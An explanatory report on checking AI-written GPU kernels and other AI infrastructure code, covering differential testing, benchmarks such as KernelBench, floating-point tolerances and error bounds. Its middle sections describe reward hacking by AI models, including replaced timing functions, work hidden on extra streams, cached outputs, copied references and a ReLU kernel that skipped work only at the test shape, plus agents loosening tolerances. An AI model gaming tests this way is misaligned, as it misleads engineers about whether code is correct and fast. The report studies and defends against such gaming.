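# Verifying AI-generated changes to the infrastructure that runs AI systems

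## AI infrastructure code and what it means to check a change to it

AI infrastructure code is the software that trains large AI models and runs them for users. A language model is stored as a very large collection of numbers called weights, and other software has to load them onto chips, do the arithmetic and turn the result into text. AI infrastructure code falls into three kinds. Kernels are functions that do the arithmetic, such as a matrix multiplication, on a graphics processing unit (GPU) or a similar chip. Serving code takes in users' requests and decides which chip handles them and when. Training pipelines feed data to a model and adjust its weights.

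Engineers used to write nearly all AI infrastructure code by hand. AI systems now write much of it, including the code that trains their successors. A mistake in this code can spoil the output of every model that runs on it. Often the mistake is what engineers call a silent fault, which causes no crash or warning.

### One request and one training step

When a user types a question into a chatbot, a router, which is part of the serving code, picks one of the many machines that hold a copy of the model. The serving code splits the question into tokens (words or pieces of words) and batches it with other people's requests, because a single request would leave most of a GPU idle. As the model processes the question, it computes intermediate results for each token that later tokens will need, and the serving code caches these so the model doesn't have to recompute them. The model then outputs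 a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampler turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token. The process repeats for each new token until the answer is complete.

Kernels do the arithmetic in every pass. Most of it is matrix multiplication, and the rest includes attention, the step in which each token draws on the tokens before it, and softmax, a function that turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Kernels have been getting larger. In *RESOLVE*, Vedadi Gargary, Ebner and colleagues (2026) attribute this to memory traffic, since a single operation usually spends longer moving data than calculating. Programmers therefore fuse several operations into one kernel to reduce trips to memory. Some recent "mega-kernels" run an entire model in one launch.

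A training step uses many of the same kernels. The pipeline takes a batch of text from the dataset, the model predicts each next token, and a loss function scores the predictions. If the model gave the correct token a probability of 0.25, the usual loss is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39; a probability of 1 gives a loss of 0. A backward pass computes the gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and the optimizer uses them to update the weights. Large models need many GPUs, so the pipeline splits the work among them (parallelism) and combines their gradients before the update. It also periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and the optimizer's state, so that the run can resume after a failure.

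The effects of a mistake last longer in training code than in serving code. A bug in serving code, such as a cache that returns one user's intermediate results to another, stops doing harm once someone fixes it. A bug in a training pipeline changes the model's weights, and fixing the code does not reverse that change.

### How much of this code AI writes

At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the production codebase in May 2026, up from single digits when the company launched its coding tool in February 2025, according to iMasters' *Anthropic admite* (2026). The share had passed 90% by September, according to Anthropic's October securities filing for its stock market listing, which Montoro (2026) reported on in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*. In the same filing, Anthropic put each engineer's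 daily contribution of code at more than 45 times the 2024 volume. Montoro points out that the company does not define a contribution, so the multiple is hard to interpret. If contributions are measured in something like lines of code, an engineer who wanted to read everything submitted under their own name would have more than 45 times as much to read each day as in 2024.

These shares describe Anthropic's code in general, and the company has not given a separate figure for infrastructure. A measure closer to the work of building models is Anthropic's estimate that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, in the wording of Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026).

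*Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) sorts the output of OpenAI's coding agents by type of work. (A coding agent is an AI system that edits and runs code by itself over many steps.) Research and infrastructure code was the largest category in January and had grown by August. Over half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still involved at least one human intervention.

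OpenAI followed this in November with *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that on tasks that would take a human two to four hours, agents succeeded without help 46% of the time in October, up from 23% in March. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents, so the rise can't be attributed to better agents alone. The article also reports that from August 1 to October 18, the unaided success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs for problems but only 25% for writing the code that runs and serves models.

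Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, restated that last number as a 75% failure rate for agents on such tasks. This slightly overstates failure, since the 75% includes tasks that an agent finished with a person's help. But the reported success rate may itself be too high, because OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether tasks had succeeded for the September report, and such a classifier can easily miss a fault that nobody has noticed yet.

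Agents work on live systems despite their low unaided success rate. The day after the November report, OpenAI described its "Performance Factory", a set of workflows in which its agent Codex finds and fixes performance problems in ChatGPT, from alert to repair.

There are no comparable shares for kernels, but *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) lists efforts by NVIDIA, Stanford researchers and several start-ups to have language models write them. Some of these groups check the kernels with tests, program analyses or reviews by other agents, but at the time of writing none offered a formal guarantee that a kernel was correct. Vedadi Gargary and colleagues describe a validation bottleneck, because agents produce kernels far faster than people can review them.

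### Two questions about a change

Suppose an agent rewrites a softmax kernel to run faster. The old kernel is the reference, the trusted program that defines what the new code should compute. The new kernel is the candidate. A reviewer has to find out whether the candidate preserves the intended behaviour and whether it adds any other behaviour.

Treating these as one question mostly works for honest mistakes. But suppose a candidate computes softmax correctly unless the first input is exactly 1234.5, in which case it returns zeros. A million random tests would very probably miss the exception. Testing every input is impractical for a real kernel, which takes in thousands or millions of numbers. A computer can try all of the roughly 4.3 billion possible inputs to a function of a single 32-bit number, but two such numbers have about 1.8 × 10^19 combinations, which would take some 585 years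 to test at a billion tests a second.

A proof that the candidate and the reference agree on every input would expose the exception, but it would cover only what the proof counts as output. Code can return the right answer and also copy a user's request elsewhere in memory or open a network connection. The answer to the second question therefore always depends on which effects the check observes. Such hidden behaviour may come from a malicious programmer or from a coding agent trained on poisoned data.

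Comparison with a reference also assumes that people want the old behaviour, but many infrastructure changes are meant to alter it. An engineer may ask for a new sampling rule, a different loss function, or a fix to a bug in the reference, and a candidate that matched the old program exactly would then be wrong. Somebody has to write a new specification that states precisely what the code must now do. Comparison with the old code can still check part of such a change. If the new sampling rule is controlled by a setting, for example, the candidate should match the old code exactly with the setting off and meet the new specification with it on.

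Some changes fall in between. Storing weights in 8 bits instead of 16 makes a model cheaper to run and changes nearly every number it computes. Engineers want the changed model to perform tasks about as well as before, not to produce identical outputs, and comparing kernels alone can't show whether it does.

### Three standards of sameness

Where a change should preserve behaviour, "the same output" can mean three things.

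- **Bitwise equality**: the two outputs agree in every bit.
- **Closeness within a tolerance**: the outputs may differ by no more than a set amount. A common rule accepts a candidate value c against a reference value r if |c − r| ≤ a + b·|r|, where a is an absolute allowance and b a relative one.
- **Equivalence over the reals**: the two programs would give identical outputs if arithmetic were exact, whatever they give on an actual chip.

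All three exist because computers approximate real numbers with a finite set of values. The standard 32-bit format, float32, uses one bit for the sign, 8 for an exponent and 23 for a fraction. That gives 2^23 evenly spaced values between each power of two and the next, so the gap between neighbouring values doubles at every power of two. One hundred million (1e8) lies between 2^26 and 2^27, where the gap is 2^26 / 2^23 = 8. The chip rounds any result that falls between two neighbouring values to the nearer one.

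Floating-point addition is not associative, which means that, unlike in ordinary arithmetic, moving the brackets can change the answer. In float32, (1e8 − 1e8) + 1 gives 1, but 1e8 + (−1e8 + 1) gives 0. The inner sum in the second expression should be −99,999,999, but float32 cannot represent that number and rounds it to −1e8, which loses the 1.

Smaller formats round more coarsely. AI chips do much of their work in 16 bits, often in a format called bfloat16, which keeps the 8 exponent bits of float32 but has only 7 bits for the fraction. Between 256 and 512, its numbers are 2 apart. A program that counts up by ones in bfloat16 stops at 256, because 257 lies halfway between two neighbours and the usual rule for ties rounds it back to 256. Kernels therefore commonly multiply 16-bit numbers but keep the running total in float32.

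A GPU gets its speed by splitting a sum among many workers, so a faster kernel nearly always adds numbers in a different order. Take the four numbers 1e8, 1, −1e8 and 1, whose exact total is 2. Added from left to right in float32, they give 1. If one worker adds the first pair and another adds the second, the combined total is 0. If the workers take alternate numbers instead, it is 2. All three are correct ways to add four numbers. Real data rarely cancels this badly, and the results usually differ only in the last few bits, but that is enough to break bitwise equality.

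Vedadi Gargary and colleagues list several sources of difference besides reordering. Some compiler settings merge a multiplication and an addition into one rounded step, and different formulas approximate the exponential function in different ways. Tensor cores, the GPU's specialized circuits for matrix multiplication, also add numbers in their own order and precision. Driscoll and colleagues conclude that optimized kernels are "almost never bit-wise equivalent" to their references.

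It would be convenient if the three standards ran from strict to lenient. They do not, as some small cases show.

| First program | Second program | Same bits? | Within a small tolerance? | Equal over the reals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1e8 − 1e8) + 1 | 1e8 + (−1e8 + 1) | No | No | Yes |
| 1e8 + 1 | 1e8 | Yes | Yes | No |
| A long sum of ordinary values | The same sum in another order | Rarely | Usually | Yes |
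| Cap values at a limit | Leave out the cap | Yes, on inputs below the limit | Yes, on inputs below the limit | No |

The last row is close to an example from Driscoll and colleagues. An optimization that drops a clipping step can look acceptable on some test inputs and still make the model less accurate. Checking whether the original and optimized code are equivalent over the real numbers would detect the missing step.

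The same check can also miss differences caused by floating-point arithmetic, as softmax shows. The plain version computes e^x for every score x and divides by the sum. The version in FlashAttention, a widely used attention kernel, subtracts the largest score seen so far before taking exponentials. The two are equal over the real numbers, as Driscoll and colleagues prove for four inputs. In float32, though, e^x overflows to infinity once x passes about 88.7. For four scores of 100, the FlashAttention version returns 0.25 four times, while the plain version divides infinity by infinity and returns "not a number".

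### Threads, barriers and data races

The workers in the adding example are threads. A thread is one sequence of instructions, and a GPU runs many thousands of them at once. The hardware groups threads into warps of 32, and warps make up blocks, which Driscoll and colleagues describe as typically having 128 to 1,024 threads. Each thread keeps its own values in a few private registers. The threads of one block also share a small, fast memory, between 48 and 256 kilobytes depending on the chip, which other blocks normally cannot reach. All blocks can reach the much larger and slower global memory. In a typical kernel, each block copies a tile of the input from global memory into shared memory, works on it there, and writes its piece of the result back to global memory.

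Threads do not stay synchronized unless the program makes them. The basic tool for this is a barrier, an instruction at which each thread in a block waits until all the others have reached it. Another kind of barrier synchronizes only threads within one warp.

Driscoll and colleagues use a four-thread softmax to show what a barrier is for. Each thread computes the exponential of one score, writes it into its own slot of shared memory, and waits at a barrier for the other three. It then reads all four slots, adds them up, and divides its own exponential by the total. If all four scores are 0, every slot holds 1, the total is 4, and every output is 0.25.

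Without the barrier, thread 0 may start adding before thread 3 has written. If slot 3 still holds a 0 from earlier, thread 0 gets a total of 3 and returns 0.33. This is a data race, which occurs when two threads touch the same memory, at least one of them writes, and nothing in the program enforces which goes first. The outcome depends on timing, so the faulty kernel may return the correct 0.25 on every test run and go wrong later, on a busier machine or a newer chip. Driscoll and colleagues cite a well-known GPU programming tutorial whose code depends on the threads of a warp staying in step automatically, a behaviour that NVIDIA dropped after version 9.0 of its CUDA programming platform.

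A kernel's output can also vary from run to run without a race. Some kernels let threads add to a common total through atomic operations, updates that the hardware completes one at a time. No update gets lost, but the order of the updates differs from run to run. Because the result of floating-point addition depends on order, the last bits of the total can change. Vedadi Gargary and colleagues therefore distinguish race freedom from determinism, the property that the same input always gives the same output, and note that neither implies the other.

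## Testing a new kernel against a trusted one

Engineers usually check a new kernel by differential testing, in which they run thený kernel and a trusted reference on the same inputs and compare the outputs. This requires test inputs and an oracle, the rule for deciding whether an output is correct. The method is the same whatever language the kernel is written in.

*KernelBench*, by Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025), is the standard example of testing a new kernel against a trusted one. It contains 250 kernel-writing tasks for AI models: 100 single operations, 100 short sequences of operations and 50 complete neural networks.

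1. The task supplies a reference in PyTorch, a widely used Python library for building AI models, and a function that generates inputs of a fixed shape and number format.
2. An AI model reads both and writes a faster replacement for the reference.
3. The test harness, the program that runs the tests, compiles the replacement. A candidate that does not compile fails.
4. The harness generates five random inputs, runs both programs on each, and checks that the outputs agree within a tolerance.
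5. The harness times both programs over repeated runs. The reference's time divided by the candidate's time is the speedup.

The final score, fast_p, is the share of tasks on which the candidate is correct and its speedup exceeds p. Suppose a model attempts four tasks, gets one wrong, and achieves speedups of 0.8, 1.3 and 2.5 on the others. Its fast_0 is 75%, its fast_1 is 50% and its fast_2 is 25%.

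Developers also use this kind of test to train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If a wrong kernel can pass the test, training may teach the model to write more kernels like it.

### What a pass establishes

A kernel that passes has compiled, run, and come close enough to the reference on five inputs of one shape. That rules out most kernels that are usually wrong, but not those that fail only occasionally. A kernel that fails on 1% of the generator's inputs will pass all five tests about 95% of the time (0.99^5). With 1,000 inputs, the number that *CUDA-L1*, by Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), uses, it will pass about 0.004% of the time.

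Running more tests helps only if the generated inputs can expose the fault. Many KernelBench tasks draw every input number from between 0 and 1. ReLU, a common operation that replaces negative numbers with 0, leaves such inputs unchanged, so a kernel that omits it will pass however many tests are run.

Du, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Checker*, estimated how often KernelBench's check misses a faulty kernel. They took correct kernels for 188 of the problems and generated 10,303 mutants, each a copy with one deliberate fault. The check missed 16.9% of the 7,384 mutants for which they had found a valid input that exposes the fault. The miss rate varied widely by type of fault.

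| Type of fault | Example | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Addition becomes subtraction | 8.7% |
| Indexing | Two axes swapped | 14.4% |
| Semantic | Ties broken the wrong way | 14.9% |
| Boundary | Last, partly filled tile left out | 22.9% |
| Synchronization | Barrier removed | 27.8% |
| Precision | Running total kept in 16 bits | 78.6% |

An arithmetic fault tends to spoil the whole output, so almost any input reveals it. A boundary fault appears only at certain input sizes. Suppose a kernel handles 256 numbers per block and wrongly rounds the number of blocks down. Given 1,024 numbers, it launches four blocks and processes them all. Given 1,000, it launches only three and leaves the last 232 unprocessed. KernelBench's shapes mostly divide evenly, so its tests rarely run the code that handles leftovers. Precision faults go undetected mainly because the tolerance is loose.

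The mutants come from fixed rules, so 16.9% does not measure how often real AI-written bugs get through. Some do, as *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) reports incorrect kernels that were scored as correct.

### Kernels that exploit the test

Mutants imitate accidental mistakes, but an AI system that optimizes for a score can also produce a kernel that scores well because of a weakness in the test rather than because it does the task faster, which is called reward hacking.

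The most detailed count of reward hacking comes from *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026), a benchmark of 235 kernel problems drawn from 124 AI models. The team ran AI agents on every problem, and their harness rejected 589 submissions (14.5%) for reward hacking. Four kinds of hack account for most of these rejections.

| Exploit | What the submission does | Rejected | Share of all submissions |
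|---|---|---|---|
| Precision downgrade | Calculates in fewer bits than the task asks for, then converts the result back | 259 | 6.4% |
| Altered timing functions | Replaces the code that reports the running time | 134 | 3.3% |
| Hidden work | Runs the calculation where the timer does not measure it | 100 | 2.5% |
| Cached output | Saves an earlier result and returns it during the timed runs | 67 | 1.6% |

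Precision downgrade is the least clear-cut of the four. Some problems don't need 32 bits, and Lin and colleagues allow lower precision if the input and output formats match and the result meets a tight tolerance. Whether a 16-bit calculation is an optimization or a violation therefore depends on the specification.

Altering the timer is never a legitimate optimization, but comparing outputs can't detect it because the kernel's output may still be correct. An engineer who deployed such a kernel would gain no speed and would be running code that tampers with other functions in its process.

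These exploits can spread quickly during training. Li and colleagues trained a model to write fast kernels and found that 82 of its 250 solutions (32.8%) put work on extra streams, which are queues of GPU work. KernelBench timed only the main stream, so it reported speedups of up to 18× for kernels that ran no faster than before. Other solutions returned an object that delayed the calculation until the correctness check read it, after the timer had stopped. Some reduced the size of the task, and some returned cached results. In a few cases, a cached result passed even though the input had changed, because the old answer was within the tolerance of the new one.

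Li and colleagues found that changing the prompt was not enough to stop the model from using extra streams. They made the timer wait for every stream and checked that each output was an ordinary tensor (an array of numbers) backed by real memory. When a kernel's reward jumped, a second AI model inspected the code, with the three most similar known hacks in its prompt. They also capped large rewards so no single kernel could dominate training. The final model's average speedup was 3.12×, and its median was 1.42×.

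Copying or calling the reference is an even simpler exploit. *Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training a model to write kernels, reports that smaller models often copied or called the PyTorch code they were supposed to replace. The scoring rule helps explain why. A correct kernel earned 0.3 points plus its speedup, and an incorrect one earned nothing. A copy of the reference has a speedup of about 1, so it earned about 1.3 points, while a real attempt with one bug earned 0. A model that rarely writes a correct kernel of its own is therefore rewarded almost only for copying.

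Switching to a stronger model only reduced the problem. On tasks that combined several operations, the stronger model sometimes rewrote the easy ones, such as ReLU, and left the compute-heavy convolution in PyTorch. Baronio and colleagues then gave zero reward to any answer that contained PyTorch's functional operators. That rule suits training a model to write kernels, but a reviewer of a production system would have no reason to forbid calls to a well-tuned library, which are often the best choice.

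### KernelBench-Verified

In July 2026, Zhang, Yu and colleagues from Meta and Stanford published *KernelBench-Verified*, a stricter version of the benchmark that changes both the timing comparison and the correctness test. They gave seven models five attempts each per problem and kept each model's fastest correct attempt.

The timing change concerns TF32, a mode in which NVIDIA's tensor cores multiply float32 numbers using only 10 of their 23 fraction bits. A PyTorch setting turns it on, but KernelBench had left it off, so a candidate could look faster than the reference just by calling NVIDIA's own matrix library in TF32 mode. Under stricter rules, using TF32 might count as a precision downgrade, but Zhang and colleagues treated it as normal practice and turned it on for the reference too.

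To pass the correctness test, a candidate had to succeed on each of four versions of the inputs: the originals, and the originals multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1.

GPT-5.5, the best of the seven models, had an average speedup of 1.43× under the old rules and 0.88× under the new ones. At 0.88×, a kernel takes about 14% longer than PyTorch. No model's average reached 1× under the new rules, but GPT-5.5 still beat PyTorch on 53% of the problems.

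Much of the lost speedup came from the fairer baseline. On sequences of operations, turning on TF32 in the baseline cut GPT-5.5's average from 1.67× to 0.88×, and the hidden tests lowered it only slightly further, to 0.85×. The hidden tests mattered more for single operations, where they cut the average from 1.37× to 1.17× before TF32 reduced it to 0.90×. Across all 250 problems, the baseline alone substantially changed the result for at least one model on 53, the hidden tests alone did so on 29, and both did on 6. GPT-5.5 reached 1.63× on sequences of operations in bfloat16, where PyTorch uses tensor cores by default, so the low averages don't mean that models can't write fast kernels.

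The most extreme hack was a ReLU kernel by GPT-5.5 with a reported speedup of 374×. It returned the input unchanged if the input had exactly the shape used in the test, and ran a correct ReLU otherwise. Testing with the negated inputs revealed the hack immediately.

The hidden tests also caught what looks like an honest mistake. One normalization kernel calculated the variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. When those two quantities are large and nearly equal, subtracting them loses most of the accurate digits. The error was below 0.0001 on the original inputs but reached 0.236 when the inputs were three times larger.

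In three other problems, the reference itself was at fault. Its operations cancel out, so the correct output is always zero. GPT-5.5 used this to write kernels that just return zeros, which run up to 235× faster. Their output matches the reference in any comparison, and Zhang and colleagues dropped the problems from the benchmark.

### Two AI judges and 453 kernels

Zhang and colleagues then had two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, review 453 kernels that had passed the new hidden tests and still beat PyTorch. Each model read every kernel beside its reference and independently decided whether the kernel was legitimate.

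Both judges flagged 6 of the kernels. Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone flagged another 8, GPT-5.5 alone flagged another 34, and neither flagged the remaining 405. In places, the paper describes all 6 as confirmed hacks, but its manual review confirmed only 4 of them.

| Task | Model and speedup | What the kernel did | Manual review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge loss | Kimi K2.6, 8.3× | Paired targets with rows instead of columns | Hack |
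| Cumulative product | GPT-5.5, 4.3× | Stopped once the running product reached 0 | Hack |
| Image feature pooling | Gemini 3 Flash, 1.1× | Used a constant in place of a calculated norm | Hack |
| Recurrent network | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 1.0× | Started from zeros instead of random numbers | Hack |
| Convolution sequence | GPT-5.5, 2.2× | Fixed the number of channels at 64 | Legitimate |
| Vision transformer | GPT-5.5, 1.7× | Fixed one dimension at 128 | Legitimate |

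The hinge loss kernel shows how a plainly wrong calculation can pass a test. The loss is the average of max(0, 1 − prediction × target). Take two rows of predictions, both (0.9, 0.1), with targets of 1 for the first column and −1 for the second. The correct loss is 0.6. The kernel applies the targets to rows instead, which gives 1.0. The test used about a billion random predictions, enough to make the two averages almost the same. The error is labeled a "hack", but it could be an indexing mistake.

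The cumulative product kernel is closer to correct than the verdict suggests. Once a running product reaches zero, multiplying it by any finite number leaves it at zero, so stopping early matters only if an infinity or a "not a number" value comes later. The two judges agreed on the label, but only GPT-5.5 gave this reason. Claude Sonnet 4.6 objected that the kernel would fail on inputs whose product never reaches zero, which is wrong because the kernel never stops early on those inputs.

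Counting only the kernels that both judges flagged also leaves out real errors. Zhang and colleagues describe the 8 that only Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged as incorrect algebraic simplifications whose results happened to fall within the tolerance. Most of the 34 that only GPT-5.5 flagged involved edge cases, such as handling "not a number" values. Someone deciding whether to deploy these kernels would do better to review every kernel that either judge flagged, a manageable 48 of the 453. The paper reports no manual review of the other 405, so nobody knows how many faults both judges missed.

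For the four confirmed hacks, Zhang and colleagues removed the test inputs and exact dimensions from the prompt and asked for new kernels. None of the new kernels had the old fault.

### Choosing better inputs

Keeping the test inputs secret makes it harder to tailor a kernel to them. Varying them also helps catch honest mistakes, but only if the variation is of a kind that exposes the fault. When Du and colleagues ran their mutants through the KernelBench-Verified test, it caught 8.5 percentage points more of them than the original test did. The new inputs contributed 4.0 points of that gain and the tighter tolerance 4.5. Multiplying inputs by a constant doesn't change their shape, so it can't reveal that a kernel mishandles a leftover tile.

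Testing edge shapes can expose faults in a new kernel. A harness can try sizes of 1, sizes just above and below a multiple of the tile size, and prime sizes. In *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026), a test that varied shapes caught all 9 deliberately faulty kernels and passed all 15 correct ones.

Zhang and colleagues kept shapes fixed because fixing a dimension in advance lets the compiler produce faster code. Changing the shape would not have caught the ReLU shortcut, which worked properly at every other size. Tests need both new values at the shapes the system will use and new shapes wherever the specification allows them. If a kernel supports only one shape, it should return an error for any other, and the harness can test that too.

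Special values can also catch errors that other test inputs miss. Vedadi Gargary and colleagues draw test inputs from ten families, including sparse data, sums that nearly cancel, values at the limits of number formats, and ties and masks that change which branch the code takes. An input with an infinity after a zero would have exposed the flaw in the cumulative product kernel.

Harsher inputs can make even a correct kernel fail, because rounding differences grow when large positive and negative numbers cancel. Du and colleagues rebuilt the random-input method of *The Correctness Illusion* from its description, since its code was not public, and their version rejected correct kernels 107 times. A harness should run each new input on a known correct kernel first and discard the input if that kernel fails.

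A few well-chosen inputs can catch more faults than many random ones. Du and colleagues caught 98.0% of the mutants with two inputs per problem, chosen from those they had already tried. When they chose the inputs using only half of the mutants, they caught 94.8% of the other half. The best pairs usually combined one ordinary random input with one aimed at a particular weakness.

### Isolating and timing the candidate

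Better inputs don't stop a candidate from interfering with the test harness. The main defence is to run each candidate in a fresh process, so that it can't alter the next test, and to keep the reference outputs where it can't reach them. Lin and colleagues prepare those outputs separately. They also copy the candidate's inputs to new memory addresses for every timed run, which defeats caches that identify an input by its address. Before each measurement, they clear one of the GPU's own caches.

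Full synchronization means the timer waits for all the candidate's work, wherever it runs. Lin and colleagues went further and banned extra streams, which also excluded some legitimate optimizations. Their harness also counts active threads and checks that the timing functions have not been replaced.

As a further check, they calculate the shortest time in which the chip could do the necessary arithmetic and move the necessary data. A kernel that appears to beat this limit triggers an audit. The kernel may be cheating, or the limit may be wrong, since the calculation ignores shortcuts that depend on the input values.

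Static checks examine code without running it. To check the kernels GPT-5 wrote during training, *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (Tehrani, Emara and colleagues, 2026) combined an AI judge with reachability analysis, which determines which parts of a program can run. This can reveal a kernel that exists in the file but is never called. Such checks need readable source code, but Lin and colleagues found submissions that contained machine code disguised as text. A strict harness would reject these submissions or build every binary itself from source that a reviewer has seen.

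Testing a kernel inside the system that will use it leaves fewer ways to cheat the test. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) puts each kernel into a real serving framework and measures how long users would wait for the first token and for each later one. The timing and accuracy programs run in separate processes that the kernel can't reach. Work hidden on another stream then either adds to the measured delay or finishes too late and corrupts the output. But a whole-system test can miss a small numerical fault that barely changes the model's answers, so it works best alongside direct comparison with the reference.

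### Inputs that no test includes

Even a very good test harness leaves nearly all possible inputs untried. To conclude from a passed test that the kernel also works on the rest, an engineer has to assume that it processes them the same way as the tested inputs. This assumption is often reasonable for a simple kernel. If every number goes through the same few instructions, a million varied numbers test those instructions thoroughly.

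The assumption fails when the code treats some inputs differently, like the softmax kernel that returned zeros only when its first input was 1234.5. A reviewer may notice such an exception by reading the code, but matching outputs can't rule one out.

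## How much numerical difference a test should allow

Most kernel tests pass a candidate when each output o and its reference value r satisfy

|o − r| ≤ atol + rtol·|r|

where atol is the absolute tolerance and rtol the relative one. Near zero, rtol·|r| shrinks to almost nothing, so atol matters most there.

PyTorch has default values for each number format, including float16, a 16-bit format with 10 fraction bits. The last two columns show what the defaults allow when r is 1.

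| Format | rtol | atol | Allowed difference | In gaps between neighbouring values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 0.016 | 0.00001 | 0.016 | About 2 |
| float16 | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.001 | About 1 |
| float32 | 0.0000013 | 0.00001 | 0.000011 | About 95 |

A comment in PyTorch's *Source code for torch.testing._comparison* points to an analysis that logged tolerances in PyTorch's own tests. The default tolerances therefore seem to reflect how PyTorch's operations behave and may not suit someone else's kernel.

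KernelBench sets atol, the absolute tolerance, to 0.01, which is far too large for some of its tasks. One task applies softmax to 393,216 scores. The outputs add up to 1, so they average about 0.0000025, roughly 1/4,000 of atol. Du and colleagues point out that a kernel that returns only zeros passes every official trial.

### Three failures of fixed tolerances

A loose tolerance can hide a serious bug. *Beyond atol and rtol* (Shi, 2026) describes such a bug in vLLM, a widely used serving framework. Mamba2 is a kind of language model layer that carries a running state from token to token, and vLLM's kernels for it process sequences in fixed-size chunks. A wrong memory offset corrupted the output whenever a sequence with an existing state started inside a chunk longer than one tile. The test used 0.5 for both atol and rtol at most chunk sizes, so a kernel that returned 0 would pass wherever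 the correct answer was between −1 and 1.

Besides its high tolerance of 0.5, the test had narrow coverage. It compared a single output head and channel, and it never ran the bfloat16 version with continuous batching, in which sequences join and leave a batch as others finish. When Shi replayed the bug on new inputs, a check with the old tolerance caught it in 75 of 80 runs, so the narrow coverage probably did more harm than the tolerance. vLLM's developers fixed the offset, improved the test and cut the tolerance to between 0.005 and 0.01. A second fault in the same code remained until a later release.

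Fixed tolerances can also reject a correct kernel, because the reference may be less accurate than the kernel being tested. RMSNorm, a common operation, divides each row of numbers by its root mean square. For one number in its gradient, a bfloat16 kernel from the open-source library Liger-Kernel returned 0.00146484, and a float64 calculation gave about 0.00146491. PyTorch's bfloat16 reference returned 0.0018158, which is 24% too high. PyTorch's default test rejected the kernel, although the kernel's error was thousands of times smaller than the reference's. Across Shi's main tests, the defaults rejected 24% of correct Liger runs.

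A 16-bit reference may round after every step, while a fused kernel often keeps its intermediate results in 32 bits, so some of the difference between their outputs can come from rounding in the reference. A more precise reference reduces this error. AWS Neuron's *Module-Level Accuracy Test Guidelines*, written for Amazon's AI chips, tell engineers to compare against a float32 reference rather than a bfloat16 one.

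Even with a better reference, the error of a correct kernel depends on its input. Shi emulated correct versions of the RMSNorm gradient kernel and looked for the smallest tolerance that would pass all of them. With ordinary random inputs, 0.00625 was enough. The tolerance had to be 20 times as large, 0.125, for rows whose mean square was close to ε, the small constant that RMSNorm adds to avoid dividing by zero. Dividing by such a small number magnifies every earlier rounding error. An engineer who sets the tolerance at 0.125 to accommodate those rows will miss many faults on ordinary ones.

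### Tolerance drift

Tolerances tend to get looser over time. Shi searched the histories of 11 open-source kernel libraries and found 125 changes that seemed to loosen a test's tolerance and 70 that seemed to tighten one. A check of 40 from each group confirmed 35 of the loosenings and 25 of the tightenings. Scaling the totals by those confirmation rates gives about 109 loosenings and 44 tightenings, a ratio of about 2.5 to 1.

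A likely reason is that engineers notice when a tolerance is too tight, because a test fails and someone has to deal with it, but not when it is too loose. In a pull request (a proposed code change) to NVIDIA's TransformerEngine library, Bertolotti (2026) raised one float32 atol from 0.00001 to 0.00005 after differences in the order of addition had caused a spurious failure. That is a reasonable response to one failure, but the test would then accept larger errors everywhere it uses that setting. An extreme case is one of Liger-Kernel's bfloat16 tests, which has an atol of 10,000.

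A coding agent that can edit the tests can also easily make a failing test pass by loosening its tolerance. Reviewers should treat a changed tolerance as a changed specification and ask for the reason.

### How large a correct kernel's error can be

A principled tolerance starts from the error that correct arithmetic can produce. The standard example is a dot product, which multiplies n pairs of numbers and adds the results. A matrix multiplication consists of many dot products.

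The unit roundoff, u, is the largest relative error that one rounding can cause. It is 2^−24 (about 0.00000006) in float32, 2^−11 in float16 and 2^−8 in bfloat16. Barring overflow and underflow, each operation returns its exact result multiplied by 1 + δ, where δ is between −u and u. The error of the whole dot product follows in four steps.

1. Multiplying a pair, aᵢ and bᵢ, gives aᵢbᵢ(1 + δ).
2. Every addition that this product passes through multiplies it by another factor of the same kind. If the kernel adds from left to right, the first product passes through n − 1 additions.
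3. No product can pass through more additions than that in any order, so none collects more than n factors. Together, n factors change a product by at most a fraction γₙ = nu/(1 − nu), provided nu is below 1. When nu is small, γₙ is close to nu.
4. Adding up these changes gives |error| ≤ γₙ · Σ|aᵢbᵢ|.

An error this large would occur only if every rounding error were as large as possible and had the same sign. *A New Approach to Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis* (Higham and Mary, 2019) instead models rounding errors as independent random variables with mean zero. Positive and negative errors then partly cancel, so the total grows with √n. The resulting bound replaces γₙ with roughly λ√n·u and holds with probability at least about 1 − 2n·exp(−λ²/2), where λ is a constant chosen to set that probability.

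For n = 4,096 in float32, nu is 2^12 × 2^−24, or about 0.00024, while √n·u is about 0.0000038 before multiplying by λ. Setting λ to 6.8 gives a bound of 0.000026, about nine times smaller than the worst case, and the chance of exceeding it is below one in a million. If the kernel kept its running total in bfloat16, nu would be 16, so the worst-case formula would not apply, and √n·u would be 0.25.

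Rounding errors are deterministic, and sometimes they don't behave like random errors. A bfloat16 counter that sticks at 256 rounds down at every further step, so its errors never cancel. In *Probabilistic Error Analysis for Inner Products*, Ipsen and Zhou (2019) found that a bound that assumes independent errors could fail for long lists of non-negative numbers. They derived another bound that doesn't assume independence and still grows with √n.

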